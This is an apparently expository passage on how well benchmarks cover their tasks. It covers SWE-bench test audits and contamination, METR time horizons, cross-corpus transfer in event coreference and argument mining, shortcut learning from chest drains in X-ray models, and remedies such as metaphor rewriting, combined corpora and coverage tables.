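The faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. A system that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Further progress would therefore depend increasingly on passing tests that a good programmer might fail.

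Contamination and strict tests are separate faults, but here they reinforce each other, because a model trained on the original fix can reproduce names that the tests require. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the project in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also probed one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

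It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A researcher making the final decision in a review by AI agents judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and engineers judged 34.1% broken in a separate review. This audit counted weak tests as a separate category. They were the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the review by agents.

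Not counting those with weak tests, 23 to 25% of the benchmark's tasks were broken in ways that mostly make passing harder, yet the best model failed only 19.7% of the benchmark. It must therefore have passed some tasks whose tests or instructions the auditors considered faulty. It may have guessed the hidden requirements from the surrounding code or remembered them.

The choice of cases largely determined which fault each study could find. OpenAI's first audit covered only problems that a model often failed, which can reveal overly strict tests but rarely reveal weak ones. METR mostly reviewed solutions that had passed, which can reveal only weak tests. It also had maintainers review 31 failed solutions to 27 issues, and they would have accepted a failed solution for only one issue. This result isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's figure, which seems to conflict with it. OpenAI had picked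 out the hardest problems and asked whether the tests *could* reject correct work, while METR's maintainers judged particular solutions and would also have rejected a working one for poor quality.

### Do the tests still rank systems correctly?

The main argument for automatic tests is that anyone can quickly rerun them on a new model without paying a maintainer to read the code. They are also more consistent than human reviewers, who rejected about a third of the human-written fixes that the same projects had previously merged. Even if scores are too high for every system, they can still rank the systems correctly, and METR says its results are no reason to stop comparing models on benchmarks.

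METR's data support this for large differences but not for small ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 problems and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 63, and maintainers also accepted far more of the newer model's work. But GPT-5 passed on 61 problems and Claude 4 Opus on 60, though maintainers would probably have preferred Claude 4 Opus's work, since METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. The adjusted gap between tests and maintainers averaged 24.2 points for all five models and 20.6 for the four Anthropic ones, which implies a gap of about 39 points for GPT-5 if each model counts equally in those averages.

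It is less clear whether the tests exaggerate the speed of progress, and METR calls its evidence for this weak. The models' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. Without GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects acceptance rose faster than the pass rate.

The difference may last, though. Developers train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score, so skills that tests measure may improve faster than the rest. METR's 2025 study suggests that language models could judge documentation and code quality during training. If that works well, the difference may be temporary.

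### Checkable and hard-to-score tasks in late 2026

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, depends on automatic scoring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length at which a model would succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success on tasks of different lengths. The tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. METR calls them "cleaner" than real work. In May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

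In November 2026, METR updated the measure by adding tasks that take people far longer and some that are hard to score (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In METR's original results, the length of task that leading models could complete had doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update shows some capabilities still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

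Newsroom America describes two of the hard-to-score tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Still, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

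AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own employees' work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks set by its staff than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates of METR's measure based on an index of benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

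Those are extrapolations, not METR's measurements of the models. METR's task lengths are also for someone new to the project. An employee who knows the code would finish sooner, which would account for part of the difference. The company tasks probably also differ in subject and difficulty, so the ratios do not show how much of the shortfall comes from automatic scoring.

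## What happens when a system leaves the corpus it was built on?

People rarely apply a system to the corpus it was developed on. A benchmark score may fail to carry over to other text for two reasons. The system's design may suit one corpus so closely that it does badly on others even after retraining. Or the design may be general enough, but a model trained on one corpus may have learned regularities that do not hold elsewhere. Bugert and colleagues tested for both problems on the three event corpora.

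### A design that suits one corpus

Barhom and colleagues built their neural system for ECB+. Bugert and colleagues tested its design by training a separate model on each corpus. Like the stronger version of the verb-matching rule, the system first groups the articles by vocabulary and then compares mentions only within a group. It tries every possible number of groups and keeps the division in which articles most resemble their own group and least resemble the others. The table gives LEA F1 for this system and the simpler feature-based system.

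| System | Grouping of articles | ECB+ | GVC | FCC-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | By vocabulary | 67.6 | 65.6 | 13.9 |
| Neural | Correct groups supplied | 67.6 | 74.8 | 32.4 |
| Feature-based | None | 60.8 | 45.6 | 39.8 |

In FCC-T, coreference links connect all the test articles, so the correct grouping puts them all in one group, which is the same as not grouping them.

On ECB+, this grouping step nearly reproduces the subtopics, so it prevents many false links and loses almost no true ones. It also saves a lot of computation. Without grouping, the neural system would have had to compare too many mentions on ECB+ and GVC, so Bugert and colleagues did not run it that way.

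On FCC-T, 95% of the links are between subtopics, and the same grouping step removes most of them before the system compares any mentions. If 100 mentions of a World Cup are spread evenly over ten groups of articles, only 450 of the 4,950 links among them lie within a group, and no later step can recover the rest. The neural system's recall on FCC-T was 27.2 without grouping and 8.6 with it, while its precision hardly changed.

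Grouping does not explain the whole difference, because even without it the neural system scored 7.4 points below the feature-based one on FCC-T. Bugert and colleagues suggest that the neural system lacks knowledge about places and participants and has no explicit treatment of time. But they ran it only once per corpus, because training and tuning it on FCC-T took ten days.

A later system casts doubt on that explanation. *Focus on what matters* (Held, Iter and Jurafsky, 2021) describes the system that Ding and colleagues later examined for its reliance on matching triggers. It has no separate features for dates or places either. It represents each mention as a list of numbers and looks up the five most similar mentions anywhere in the collection, without grouping articles. A second model then compares the mentions in each pair, using three sentences of context on either side. Its LEA F1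 is 74.0 on ECB+, 80.6 on GVC and 51.6 on FCC-T. One design can therefore serve all three corpora if it doesn't assume that coreferring mentions come from similar articles.

Held and colleagues also compared this version with one that reads only the sentence containing each mention. The extra context raised B³ F1 by 3.0 points on ECB+, 7.0 on FCC-T and 9.5 on GVC. A group that worked only on ECB+ would have seen the smallest benefit and might have decided the context was not worth the extra computing.

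### Models moved to another corpus

For the second test, Bugert and colleagues applied trained models of the feature-based system to corpora they had not been trained on. The neural system was too slow to include. The table gives LEA F1 scores for these models and, for comparison, for plain verb matching, which needs no training. The overall figure is the harmonic mean of the three scores.

| Trained on | ECB+ | FCC-T | GVC | Overall |
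|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB+ | 60.8 | 14.1 | 28.3 | 24.5 |
| FCC-T | 24.9 | 39.8 | 6.8 | 14.1 |
| GVC | 49.5 | 24.9 | 45.6 | 36.4 |
| FCC-T and GVC | 42.0 | 40.0 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| All three | 33.4 | 36.5 | 35.0 | 34.9 |
| None (verb matching) | 43.1 | 26.2 | 13.6 | 22.2 |

Every model does much worse on the corpora it was not trained on, except that the model trained on GVC does slightly better on ECB+ than on GVC. Even so, it falls well short of the model trained on ECB+ there. In four of the six cases where a model trained on a single corpus is tested on another, it does worse than verb matching.

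These losses more likely arose because the model trained on ECB+ had learned to treat similarity between articles as a sign of coreference than because it lacked skills that ECB+ doesn't require. Document similarity was among its most important features. It had no features that directly compare times or participants, and the masking tests suggested that FCC-T depends on both. But a system that can't tell matches apart by date or team should link too many mentions, and on FCC-T this model linked too few. Its recall was 8.5, while its precision was 41.4, higher than the 30.4 precision of the model trained on FCC-T.

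The missing skills may matter more on GVC, where the model trained on ECB+ had a precision of 32.1. The model trained on GVC, which can compare publication dates, had a precision of 56.5.

The corpora also differ in how common coreference is. By the published counts, about 2.3% of all possible pairs of mentions corefer in FCC-T, compared with 0.11% in ECB+ and GVC. Training on FCC-T therefore favors linking mentions often, which produces many false links on a corpus where true links are twenty times rarer. On GVC, the model trained on FCC-T found most of the links (recall 75.0), but its precision was 3.6. Using a small labelled sample of the new corpus to reset the cutoff for joining groups would show how much of such a loss comes from this difference alone.

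Other differences have little to do with understanding events. Football reports and crime reports use different verbs, and the corpora also differ in whether they supply publication dates and link actions to their participants, times and places. A low score on a new corpus shows that a model doesn't transfer, but explaining why requires other evidence, such as the direction of its errors.

### Training on several corpora at once

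Bugert and colleagues recommend joint training because the model trained on FCC-T and GVC has the best overall score, 40.9 against 36.4 for GVC alone. Much of that advantage comes from the joint model's three scores being closer together, since their plain average is 40.9, against 40.0 for the GVC model. Held and colleagues report B³ results for the same system, and on that metric the joint model scores 54.0 overall and the GVC model 54.4.

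The stronger system by Held and colleagues benefits more from joint training. Trained on all three corpora, it has an overall B³ F1 of 71.6 and loses only 2.9 to 5.0 points per corpus compared with models tailored to each. Their best model trained on one corpus scores 59.0, so the gain from joint training is 12.6 points. Held and colleagues report a gain of 17.2 points, but they compare their joint model with the best model by Bugert and colleagues, so that figure also includes the effect of a better system.

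These joint models were trained on either all three corpora in the comparison or two of them, so their overall scores are weak evidence of how they would perform on a new kind of material. The same published tables allow a stricter comparison, limited to models tested on a corpus that was not in their training data. The scores for Bugert and colleagues are LEA F1, and those for Held and colleagues are B³ F1.

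| Unseen test corpus | Bugert: better single corpus | Bugert: both others | Held: better single corpus | Held: both others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB+ | 49.5 | 42.0 | 58.9 | 32.2 |
| FCC-T | 24.9 | 30.5 | 47.3 | 39.7 |
| GVC | 28.3 | 28.1 | 64.5 | 64.4 |

Training on both other corpora beat training on the better one alone in only one of six cases. Someone with new material wouldn't know in advance which corpus is better, and joint training gives some protection against a bad choice, since it beat the average of the two single-corpus models in four of the six cases. Still, most of the benefit of joint training in these studies came from having seen examples from the test corpus.

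### Seventeen datasets of arguments

Three corpora are too few to show how common such losses are. Argument mining, the automatic detection of arguments in text, has many more. In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) surveyed 52 papers with datasets and chose 17 datasets that label each sentence or tweet as an argument or not. From each, they drew 850 examples of both kinds. They trained four transformer language models (BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and WRAP) on each dataset separately and tested each model on all 17. WRAP had extra training meant to help it recognise arguments on any topic.

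The score is macro F1, the average of the F1 for arguments and the F1 for other sentences. Random guessing gets about 0.5. The best model averaged 0.79 when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. When the training and test datasets differed, 97% of the scores were below that average, 62% were below 0.65 and 8% were below 0.5. Feger and colleagues chose the training settings using a sample of the target dataset, so a user without labelled data might do slightly worse.

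To find out what the models had learned, they then removed punctuation and function words such as "the", "against" and "because", which make up about half of each sentence. This leaves mostly the subject matter. For example, "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" becomes "increase routes people transport easily".

The change made surprisingly little difference within a single dataset. The best score fell by 0.07 on average, and only from 0.89 to 0.87 on a dataset of medical abstracts. The main exception was AEC, a set of online debates, where the best score fell from 0.96 to 0.59. Its labels depend on five expressions, "so", "if", "but", "first" and "I agree that", which the change mostly deleted. No model trained on AEC scored above 0.63 on another dataset.

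A system can therefore do well on most of these datasets without the words that usually mark reasoning. Feger and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shortcuts in the content words. This is plausible, because the arguments in a dataset are often about different things from the other sentences. But the content words also convey part of the argument. A reader can still guess that "increase routes people transport easily" is a proposal with a reason. Many arguments also contain no "because", and Feger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these implicit arguments from the rest.

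The effect of removing words across datasets is harder to interpret. BERT's average over all pairings fell only from 0.58 to 0.56, and RoBERTa's stayed at 0.57. Feger and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had not learned how arguments are constructed, but scores so close to 0.5 have little room to fall. WRAP started highest, at 0.61, and also fell to 0.56, so it seems to have learned something about the structure of arguments from its extra training.

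### When datasets disagree about what an argument is

The datasets do not share one task definition, so the result is harder to interpret than the one for event coreference, where Bugert and colleagues applied the same definition throughout. Eleven of the 17 datasets count a sentence as an argument if it contains a claim, but they define "claim" differently, for instance as a conclusion or as a stance on a topic. UKP, a collection from mixed sources, requires evidence or reasoning for or against the topic. ACQUA marks comparisons, such as a preference for one database program over another. WEBIS labels text by where users put it on a debate page, so anything in the introduction is labeled as not an argument.

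A model that had perfectly learned one of the claim-based definitions would mark a claim without a reason as an argument, which would be counted as an error on UKP. The error would arise because the second dataset sets a different task under the same name, not because the model failed to transfer a skill.

Differing definitions can't be the whole explanation, since some transfers between datasets with different definitions work well. Models trained on UKP scored above 0.75 on two claim-based datasets, one of medical abstracts and one of Wikipedia articles. A shared definition doesn't guarantee success either. The best transfer between claim-based datasets that Feger and colleagues single out, at 0.82, was from one collection of scientific texts to another, and these overlap in subject as well as in definition. Annotators could measure the effect of definitions directly by relabeling a sample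 of one dataset by the rules of another. Their agreement with the original labels would show how high a transferred model could reasonably score.

Feger and colleagues also trained models on 16 datasets at a time and tested them on the seventeenth. Average scores rose to between 0.63 and 0.66, from between 0.56 and 0.61 for training on one dataset. Unlike the event corpora, these datasets therefore give some evidence that joint training helps with unseen data. However, the models also had 16 times as many training examples, so the variety of the data may not explain the whole gain. Results varied widely by dataset. On IAM, a mixed collection on 123 topics, the best model came within 0.03 of the score reached by training on IAM itself, but on AEC it fell short by 0.39.

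### Predicting a relation without reading the arguments

An earlier study, *Dissecting Content and Context in Argumentative Relation Analysis* (Opitz and Frank, 2019), shows how a model can learn from its corpus to ignore the text it should judge. The study used 402 student essays in which annotators had marked individual arguments and whether one supports or attacks another. One argument might be that legalising marijuana increases its use by teenagers. A second argument, that legalisation lets the government set age limits, attacks the first, and a writer would probably introduce it with "however".

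The annotators had left such connecting words outside the marked arguments, so Opitz and Frank could train one classifier on the arguments alone, another on only the surrounding text and the argument's position, and a third on everything. The table gives macro F1 out of 100.

| Task | Arguments only | Surroundings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an argument supports or attacks | 57.3 | 67.0 | 69.3 |
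| Label the relation between two linked arguments | 56.3 | 70.8 | 68.5 |
| The same, with unrelated pairs included | 43.4 | 59.3 | 56.1 |

In all three tasks, the classifier that wasn't given the arguments beat the one given only the arguments. In two of them, it also beat the classifier given everything. Much of the corpus can therefore be solved without the arguments, but this doesn't show how much the arguments could contribute. A current language model would surely get more out of the content than these classifiers, which used word counts, grammar rules and simple word representations.

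Within an essay, "however" is legitimate evidence, since writers use it to tell readers how two arguments relate. It stops being evidence when someone collects arguments from thousands of web pages and wants to know which ones conflict, because the word before an argument then refers to something else on its original page. Opitz and Frank imitated this situation by giving each test argument the surroundings of another. The classifiers that used the surroundings now did worse than the one that used only the arguments, by more than 50 points in some categories. Opitz and Frank concede that random swapping is artificial. On real pages, the word would sometimes fit by chance, but a system would have no reason to rely on it.

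### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

A medical corpus can leave out much of the patient group a system is meant for. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is clearly visible on an X-ray. A pneumothorax can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

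Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays labelled for 14 conditions. The model reproduces CheXNet, a well-known system whose developers had compared it with radiologists. A radiologist reviewed the pneumothorax cases the model had missed and saw no chest drain in many of them. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test data and found a drain in 80%.

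The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Guessing would score 0.5. If all three comparisons used the same images, the overall figure should be about 0.91, so the groups probably differed slightly. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found the same pattern on this collection and on CheXpert, another large one.

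The drain is a shortcut, but even if the model ignored drains, the corpus would still have a coverage gap. Only a fifth of its pneumothorax test cases are patients who most need a diagnosis, so the overall score mostly measures how well a model finds patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. Readers can't tell this from the label "pneumothorax" or from results on a test set drawn from the same collection.

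Later evidence from a Munich hospital is worse. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, tested CheXNet on X-rays of patients lying down. They compared patients who had a pneumothorax but no tube with patients who had a tube but no pneumothorax. The AUROC was close to chance, between 0.48 and 0.59 depending on the size of the pneumothorax. When only the patients with a pneumothorax had tubes, it reached 0.875.

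That comparison is deliberately extreme because it sets the shortcut against the right answer. A second test, closer to ordinary use, included 563 X-rays from the emergency unit that showed no tubes or other foreign material. CheXNet's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.719, compared with 0.889 in its original publication. Junior radiologists reached 0.964 as a group, and junior doctors from other departments reached 0.837.

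CheXNet's large loss on pneumothorax probably comes more from the drains in its training data than from the change of hospital, equipment and patients. That change could lower any model's score, but on the same emergency X-rays CheXNet did at least as well as originally published on several other conditions, including fluid around the lungs (0.897 against 0.864) and pneumonia (0.876 against 0.768).

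The shortcut can also affect groups of patients unequally. Earlier studies found that models detect pneumothorax less reliably in one sex than in the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that this gap was statistically significant on CheXpert with the natural distribution of drains, but not after the researchers balanced the prevalence of drains.

Such systems can learn to detect untreated cases. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, trained a system on X-rays in which annotators had outlined every pneumothorax to teach it where to look. Its AUROC was 0.831 without chest tubes and 0.892 with them. An earlier version, trained with outlines for about half of the positive cases, had scored 0.601 and 0.767. The final version also trained on images from more hospitals, including a small share from the hospital that supplied the test images,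 so the outlines may not account for all of the gain.

Recent clinical tests do not settle whether commercial products have the same weakness. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested one product on 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, using CT scans to confirm each diagnosis. The product detected 90% of the 21 pneumothoraces visible on the X-rays, but 21 cases are too few for a useful comparison of patients with and without drains.

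## How can coverage be improved, and what may a score claim?

Researchers who find that a corpus covers too little of its task can make the examples harder, combine the corpus with others, or delete items that need too little skill. They can also leave the data alone and claim less for the score. The first three options require labour or money, and they improve coverage only if they add cases that need the missing skills. In ECB+, systems seldom have to tell events apart by participants, time or place, so a remedy should add cases where they must.

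### Rewriting events as metaphors

Ahmed, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Harder Cross-document Event Coreference Resolution Datasets using Metaphoric Paraphrasing*, made ECB+ harder by changing its wording. They had GPT-4 generate five metaphors for each action word and select the most coherent one. One version of the resulting corpus, ECB+META, uses single words, so that "killing" becomes "slaying", and the other uses phrases such as "snuffing out the flame of life of". The rewritten mentions keep their original coreference labels, so annotators did not have to repeat the expensive work of comparing mentions and only corrected some of the markings that show where each new action word is.

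The table gives CoNLL F1 for systems tested on both versions. The neural systems were trained only on ordinary ECB+ text. To reduce computation, each system first selects likely pairs, either by matching words or by a learned measure of similarity.

| System | Pairs selected by | ECB+ | Single-word metaphors | Phrase metaphors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-matching rule | Matching words | 74.1 | 49.8 | 54.0 |
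| Neural | Matching words | 78.1 | 60.9 | 50.6 |
| Neural | Learned similarity | 78.0 | 71.4 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4 | Matching words | 78.2 | 62.5 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4 | Learned similarity | 67.7 | 60.2 | 55.5 |

Part of the loss comes from the selection step. With phrase metaphors, the highest recall a system could reach after selection fell from 81.5 to 51.3 when selection matched words, but only from 94.9 to 85.6 when it used learned similarity. The neural system that used learned similarity lost 23.2 points on phrases, compared with 6.6 on single-word metaphors.

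*Piecing Together Cross-Document Coreference Resolution Datasets* (Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues, 2026) tested a cruder rule, which links mentions whose main words share a dictionary form. On events, the rule's CoNLL F1 fell from 61.1 on ECB+ to 28.3 on the phrase version. On people, places and things, which GPT-4 had not been asked to rewrite, it stayed at about 60. The published event results contain a mistake somewhere, because CoNLL F1 is the average of three component scores, and those average 54.5 and 29.9. The score falls by about half either way. The 28.3 is not comparable with the 54.0 in the table, partly because the paper leaves out groups with only one mention, and including such groups can inflate scores.

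ECB+META may test a missing skill or only an unusual style. Recognising the same action described in different words is part of the task, and the rewritten text still seems to contain the necessary information. A human annotator reached the same verdict on whether mentions corefer about 98% of the time, with or without metaphors. But one rewritten sentence describes the navy's interception of three pirate ships as casting a net over them "in a single orchestrated symphony". Few reporters write like that, and a system could fail on such sentences yet handle the ordinary variety of news writing well.

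Retraining would help settle the question, as it does for masked text. If a system trained on metaphorical news regained most of the performance it had lost, unfamiliar style would be the likely cause of the drop. Ahmed and colleagues rewrote only the validation and test portions, so someone would first have to rewrite the training portion.

Even if the difficulty is genuine, it mostly concerns the action, the one component that ECB+ already tests. Participants, time and place matter most when two different events share an action word, and metaphors make this rarer. The same main word appears in an average of 2.22 groups in ECB+, 1.90 in the phrase version and 16.48 in GVC. The phrase version's average may be lower than ECB+'s partly because it covers only 18 of the 43 topics. But Ahmed and colleagues also found pairs that the neural system had wrongly linked in ECB+ and correctly separated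 after the rewriting, because their action words no longer matched.

A system that can't match the actions may have to use names and places to find the true links. Removing the names and places from the rewritten text would show whether it does. Until someone tries this, ECB+META is best seen as a harder test of recognising actions.

### Combining corpora and annotating more of each text

The crude rule's results come from uCDCR, a collection in which Zhukova and colleagues converted twelve English coreference datasets to one format. They fixed errors in how the texts were split into words and added missing information, such as the main word of each mention. The collection has 183,578 mentions, mostly from news but also from emails and scientific articles. Combining existing data costs far less than annotating new text, and it lets researchers test one system on many corpora without writing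 new code for each.

The table shows some of the datasets. The second column gives the average number of different main words in a group, and the third gives the average number of groups that share a main word.

| Dataset | Main words per group | Groups per main word | CoNLL F1 of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEC-Eng (events linked in Wikipedia) | 1.96 | 6.12 | 83.0 |
| FCC-T | 4.90 | 4.32 | 64.7 |
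| ECB+ | 2.61 | 2.22 | 60.9 |
| GVC | 3.09 | 16.48 | 52.6 |
| ECB+META, phrases | 4.22 | 1.90 | 47.1 |
| HyperCoref (events linked in news) | 5.47 | 5.75 | 45.6 |
| CD2CR (news and science) | 3.21 | 1.97 | 42.4 |
| Average of all twelve | | | 57.0 |

Of the twelve datasets, ECB+ has the second-lowest lexical diversity on two of the four measures and the third-lowest on the measure in the table. It ranks fourth highest on the remaining measure, the number of different main words in the whole test set, because its topics are so varied. The rule scores only four points higher on ECB+ than on average, and three of the datasets are easier for it, so ECB+ is not unusually easy by this test. ECB+ is narrow more because the wording varies little within each group and different events seldom share a word.

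The average also leaves out one skill that the collection could test, finding links between subtopics. By default, Zhukova and colleagues score links only within a subtopic. When they included links between subtopics, the rule's score on FCC-T fell from 64.7 to 41.0, while on ECB+ it fell only to 59.6. Reporting only the default average would therefore leave out most of what FCC-T adds.

The study tests only this rule and leaves modern systems to future work. It shows where matching words is enough, but not which skills the other cases require. In the earlier experiments with three corpora, joint training helped mainly on corpora that had supplied some of the training examples. Keeping whole datasets out of training would therefore be more informative than training on all twelve. Even then, a low score could reflect different definitions, because some datasets link mentions that are only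 nearly identical and ECB+ does not.

Annotators can also find varied wording in ordinary news. Zhukova, Hamborg and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Word Choices, Same Reference*, reannotated 25 ECB+ articles under looser rules. Like the NewsWCL50 rules, these captured more varied descriptions of Warren Jeffs, including "a victim of religious persecution". This approach avoids the artificial style of the metaphors but partly changes the task. For an earthquake, the new annotation puts the dead, the injured and the missing in one group, while ECB+ keeps them apart. A system that learned this grouping would be wrong under the ECB+ definition.

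In *LegalCore* (2025), annotators marked events of every type, instead of a chosen few, in 100 legal contracts. This makes it a fairer test of finding events, though in contracts rather than news. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the annotation of whole documents because existing event corpora are small and lack diversity.

### Counting what each item requires

A coverage table would show which skills a benchmark tests. The benchmark's developers would list the skills in the task definition, count the items that require each one, and report a separate score for each. The table below is an invented example covering 1,000 pairs of mentions that refer to different events, grouped by the easiest way to tell the events apart.

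| What separates the two events | Pairs | System X correct | System Y correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different actions | 900 | 98% | 92% |
| Same action, different participants | 60 | 40% | 90% |
| Same action and participants, different times | 40 | 25% | 80% |
| Only the place differs | 0 | no data | no data |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 91.6% | 91.4% |

System X has the higher total but is much worse at using participants and time. Neither system's score supports any claim about places.

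The labels for such a table take less work to make than a new corpus. *Not All Disneys Are the Same* (2026) labels an existing coreference corpus for metonymy, the use of a name for something related to it, such as "the Kremlin" for the Russian government. Leading systems and language models did worse on groups with metonymic mentions than on literal ones, a difference that the overall score for the corpus had not shown.

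However, small cells give imprecise results. With 40 pairs and a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone can move a result by about 12 points in either direction. The labels may also misstate what a system needs, because, like the demand ratings of language-model benchmarks, they describe how an item ought to be solved, and a system may find another way. A removal test within each row would check this. If System Y still got 90% of the second row right after retraining without participants, those pairs would not require participants.

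The same kind of table can show gaps across many benchmarks. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller et al., 2026) started from 30.9 billion web documents and assigned a region to the 26% whose web addresses suggested one. It then estimated which cultural topics these documents covered, for each combination of language and region with enough text, and sorted 277 benchmarks of cultural knowledge and behaviour by the same topics and regions. Each of the table's 266 cells (14 topics by 19 regions) contained at least 50 web documents, but 56 cells (21%) had no benchmark. The Caribbean had none for 11 of the 14 topics, and Central America had none for 10. Dividing the regions by language also revealed gaps in well-studied places. British English, the largest group with 1.33 billion documents, had no benchmark for 8 of the topics.

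These counts are less exact than they look. Two people labelled the benchmarks and could give each one several topics, but on average only 43% of the topics chosen by either person were chosen by both. Agreement on the topics of the web documents was also weak, though the coverage counts remained stable when Al Ghussin and colleagues repeatedly varied those labels at random. An earlier version of the table, based on only about a fiftieth of the English text, seemed to show that the web had too little material about the Caribbean on every topic. That gap disappeared when they used all the text.

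An empty cell is also stronger evidence than a filled one. If no benchmark covers a topic in a region, existing scores can't support claims about it. A filled cell shows only that a benchmark includes the topic, and a model might still score well on it by using shortcuts.

### Filtering, adding and asking questions

Benchmark makers can use removal tests as a filter, deleting items that a model solves without the premise, passage or image, as in MMStar. But they need repeated trials to avoid deleting items that the model solved by luck, and the deletions can create new clues. Filtering also can't add missing information, such as the publication dates of ECB+ articles.

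Some benchmark makers filter more aggressively and keep only the items that a chosen model gets wrong with the full input. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that this adversarial filtering can reduce coverage. For instance, if the chosen model handles negation well, the filter removes most items with negation, and a later model that is bad at negation scores only slightly lower for it. A new model can also reach the top of the ranking by making different mistakes from the chosen model, even if it doesn't make fewer, because the filter has removed the items that would expose its mistakes. Filtering by removal test is safer here because it keeps items that a model can solve only with the full input.

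Bowman and Dahl would rather add test items than remove them. Experts can write extra examples where they notice gaps or shortcuts. Organisers can also pay crowdworkers a bonus for avoiding overused words, which improved a Chinese inference corpus without dictating what people wrote. Larger test sets also make smaller improvements detectable. A few thousand examples are enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81%, but detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. By their estimate, 500,000 simple inference examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. They compare this with the research time and computing wasted when nobody can measure progress. Few university groups could pay that much, though it is a small sum for a large AI company.

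Checklists take little effort to use. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) proposes twelve items for benchmark makers and eight for benchmark users. The first item asks for a clear task definition that lists the capabilities needed to solve the benchmark's items, and another asks for simple baselines that could reveal shortcuts. Gevers and colleagues applied the list to three popular benchmarks, SuperGLUE, WinoGrande and ARC-AGI, and all three passed both items. Passing shows that the makers provided a definition and some baselines, but not that the benchmark's items require every capability in the definition. To establish that, a checklist would have to ask for a removal test for each capability.

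Major conferences require less in the checklists that authors must complete. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) sorts four decades of criticism of language-technology evaluation into 22 concerns. The Association for Computational Linguistics checklist covers eight of them, and the checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, covers six. Neither covers whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to, or whether it contains shortcuts. These totals are generous, because the review counts a concern as covered if the checklist addresses any part of it.

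### Is there a full task to cover?

All these remedies assume that there is a whole task to measure coverage against. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) reject this assumption for general abilities such as "language understanding" or "visual understanding". They argue that any dataset, however large, is finite and comes from particular people and places, so it cannot represent an ability that is supposed to apply everywhere.

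Their examples are two influential benchmarks, GLUE and ImageNet. GLUE's creators collected 30 proposals for their set of language tests through an informal survey of colleagues, then narrowed them down partly by practical matters such as licensing. No theory of language understanding determined the selection. ImageNet's creators described their huge collection of labelled photographs as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. Yet of the images in its 2011 version whose origin could be traced, 45% came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

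For a task as vague as language understanding, this argument is convincing. Nobody can list all the skills, so nobody can say what share of them a benchmark requires. Event coreference is different because its definition names four components, and a researcher can check each one. Raji and colleagues accept benchmarks for concrete tasks with a clear scope and context. They also recommend other ways to study a system, such as removing its parts to see what each contributes.

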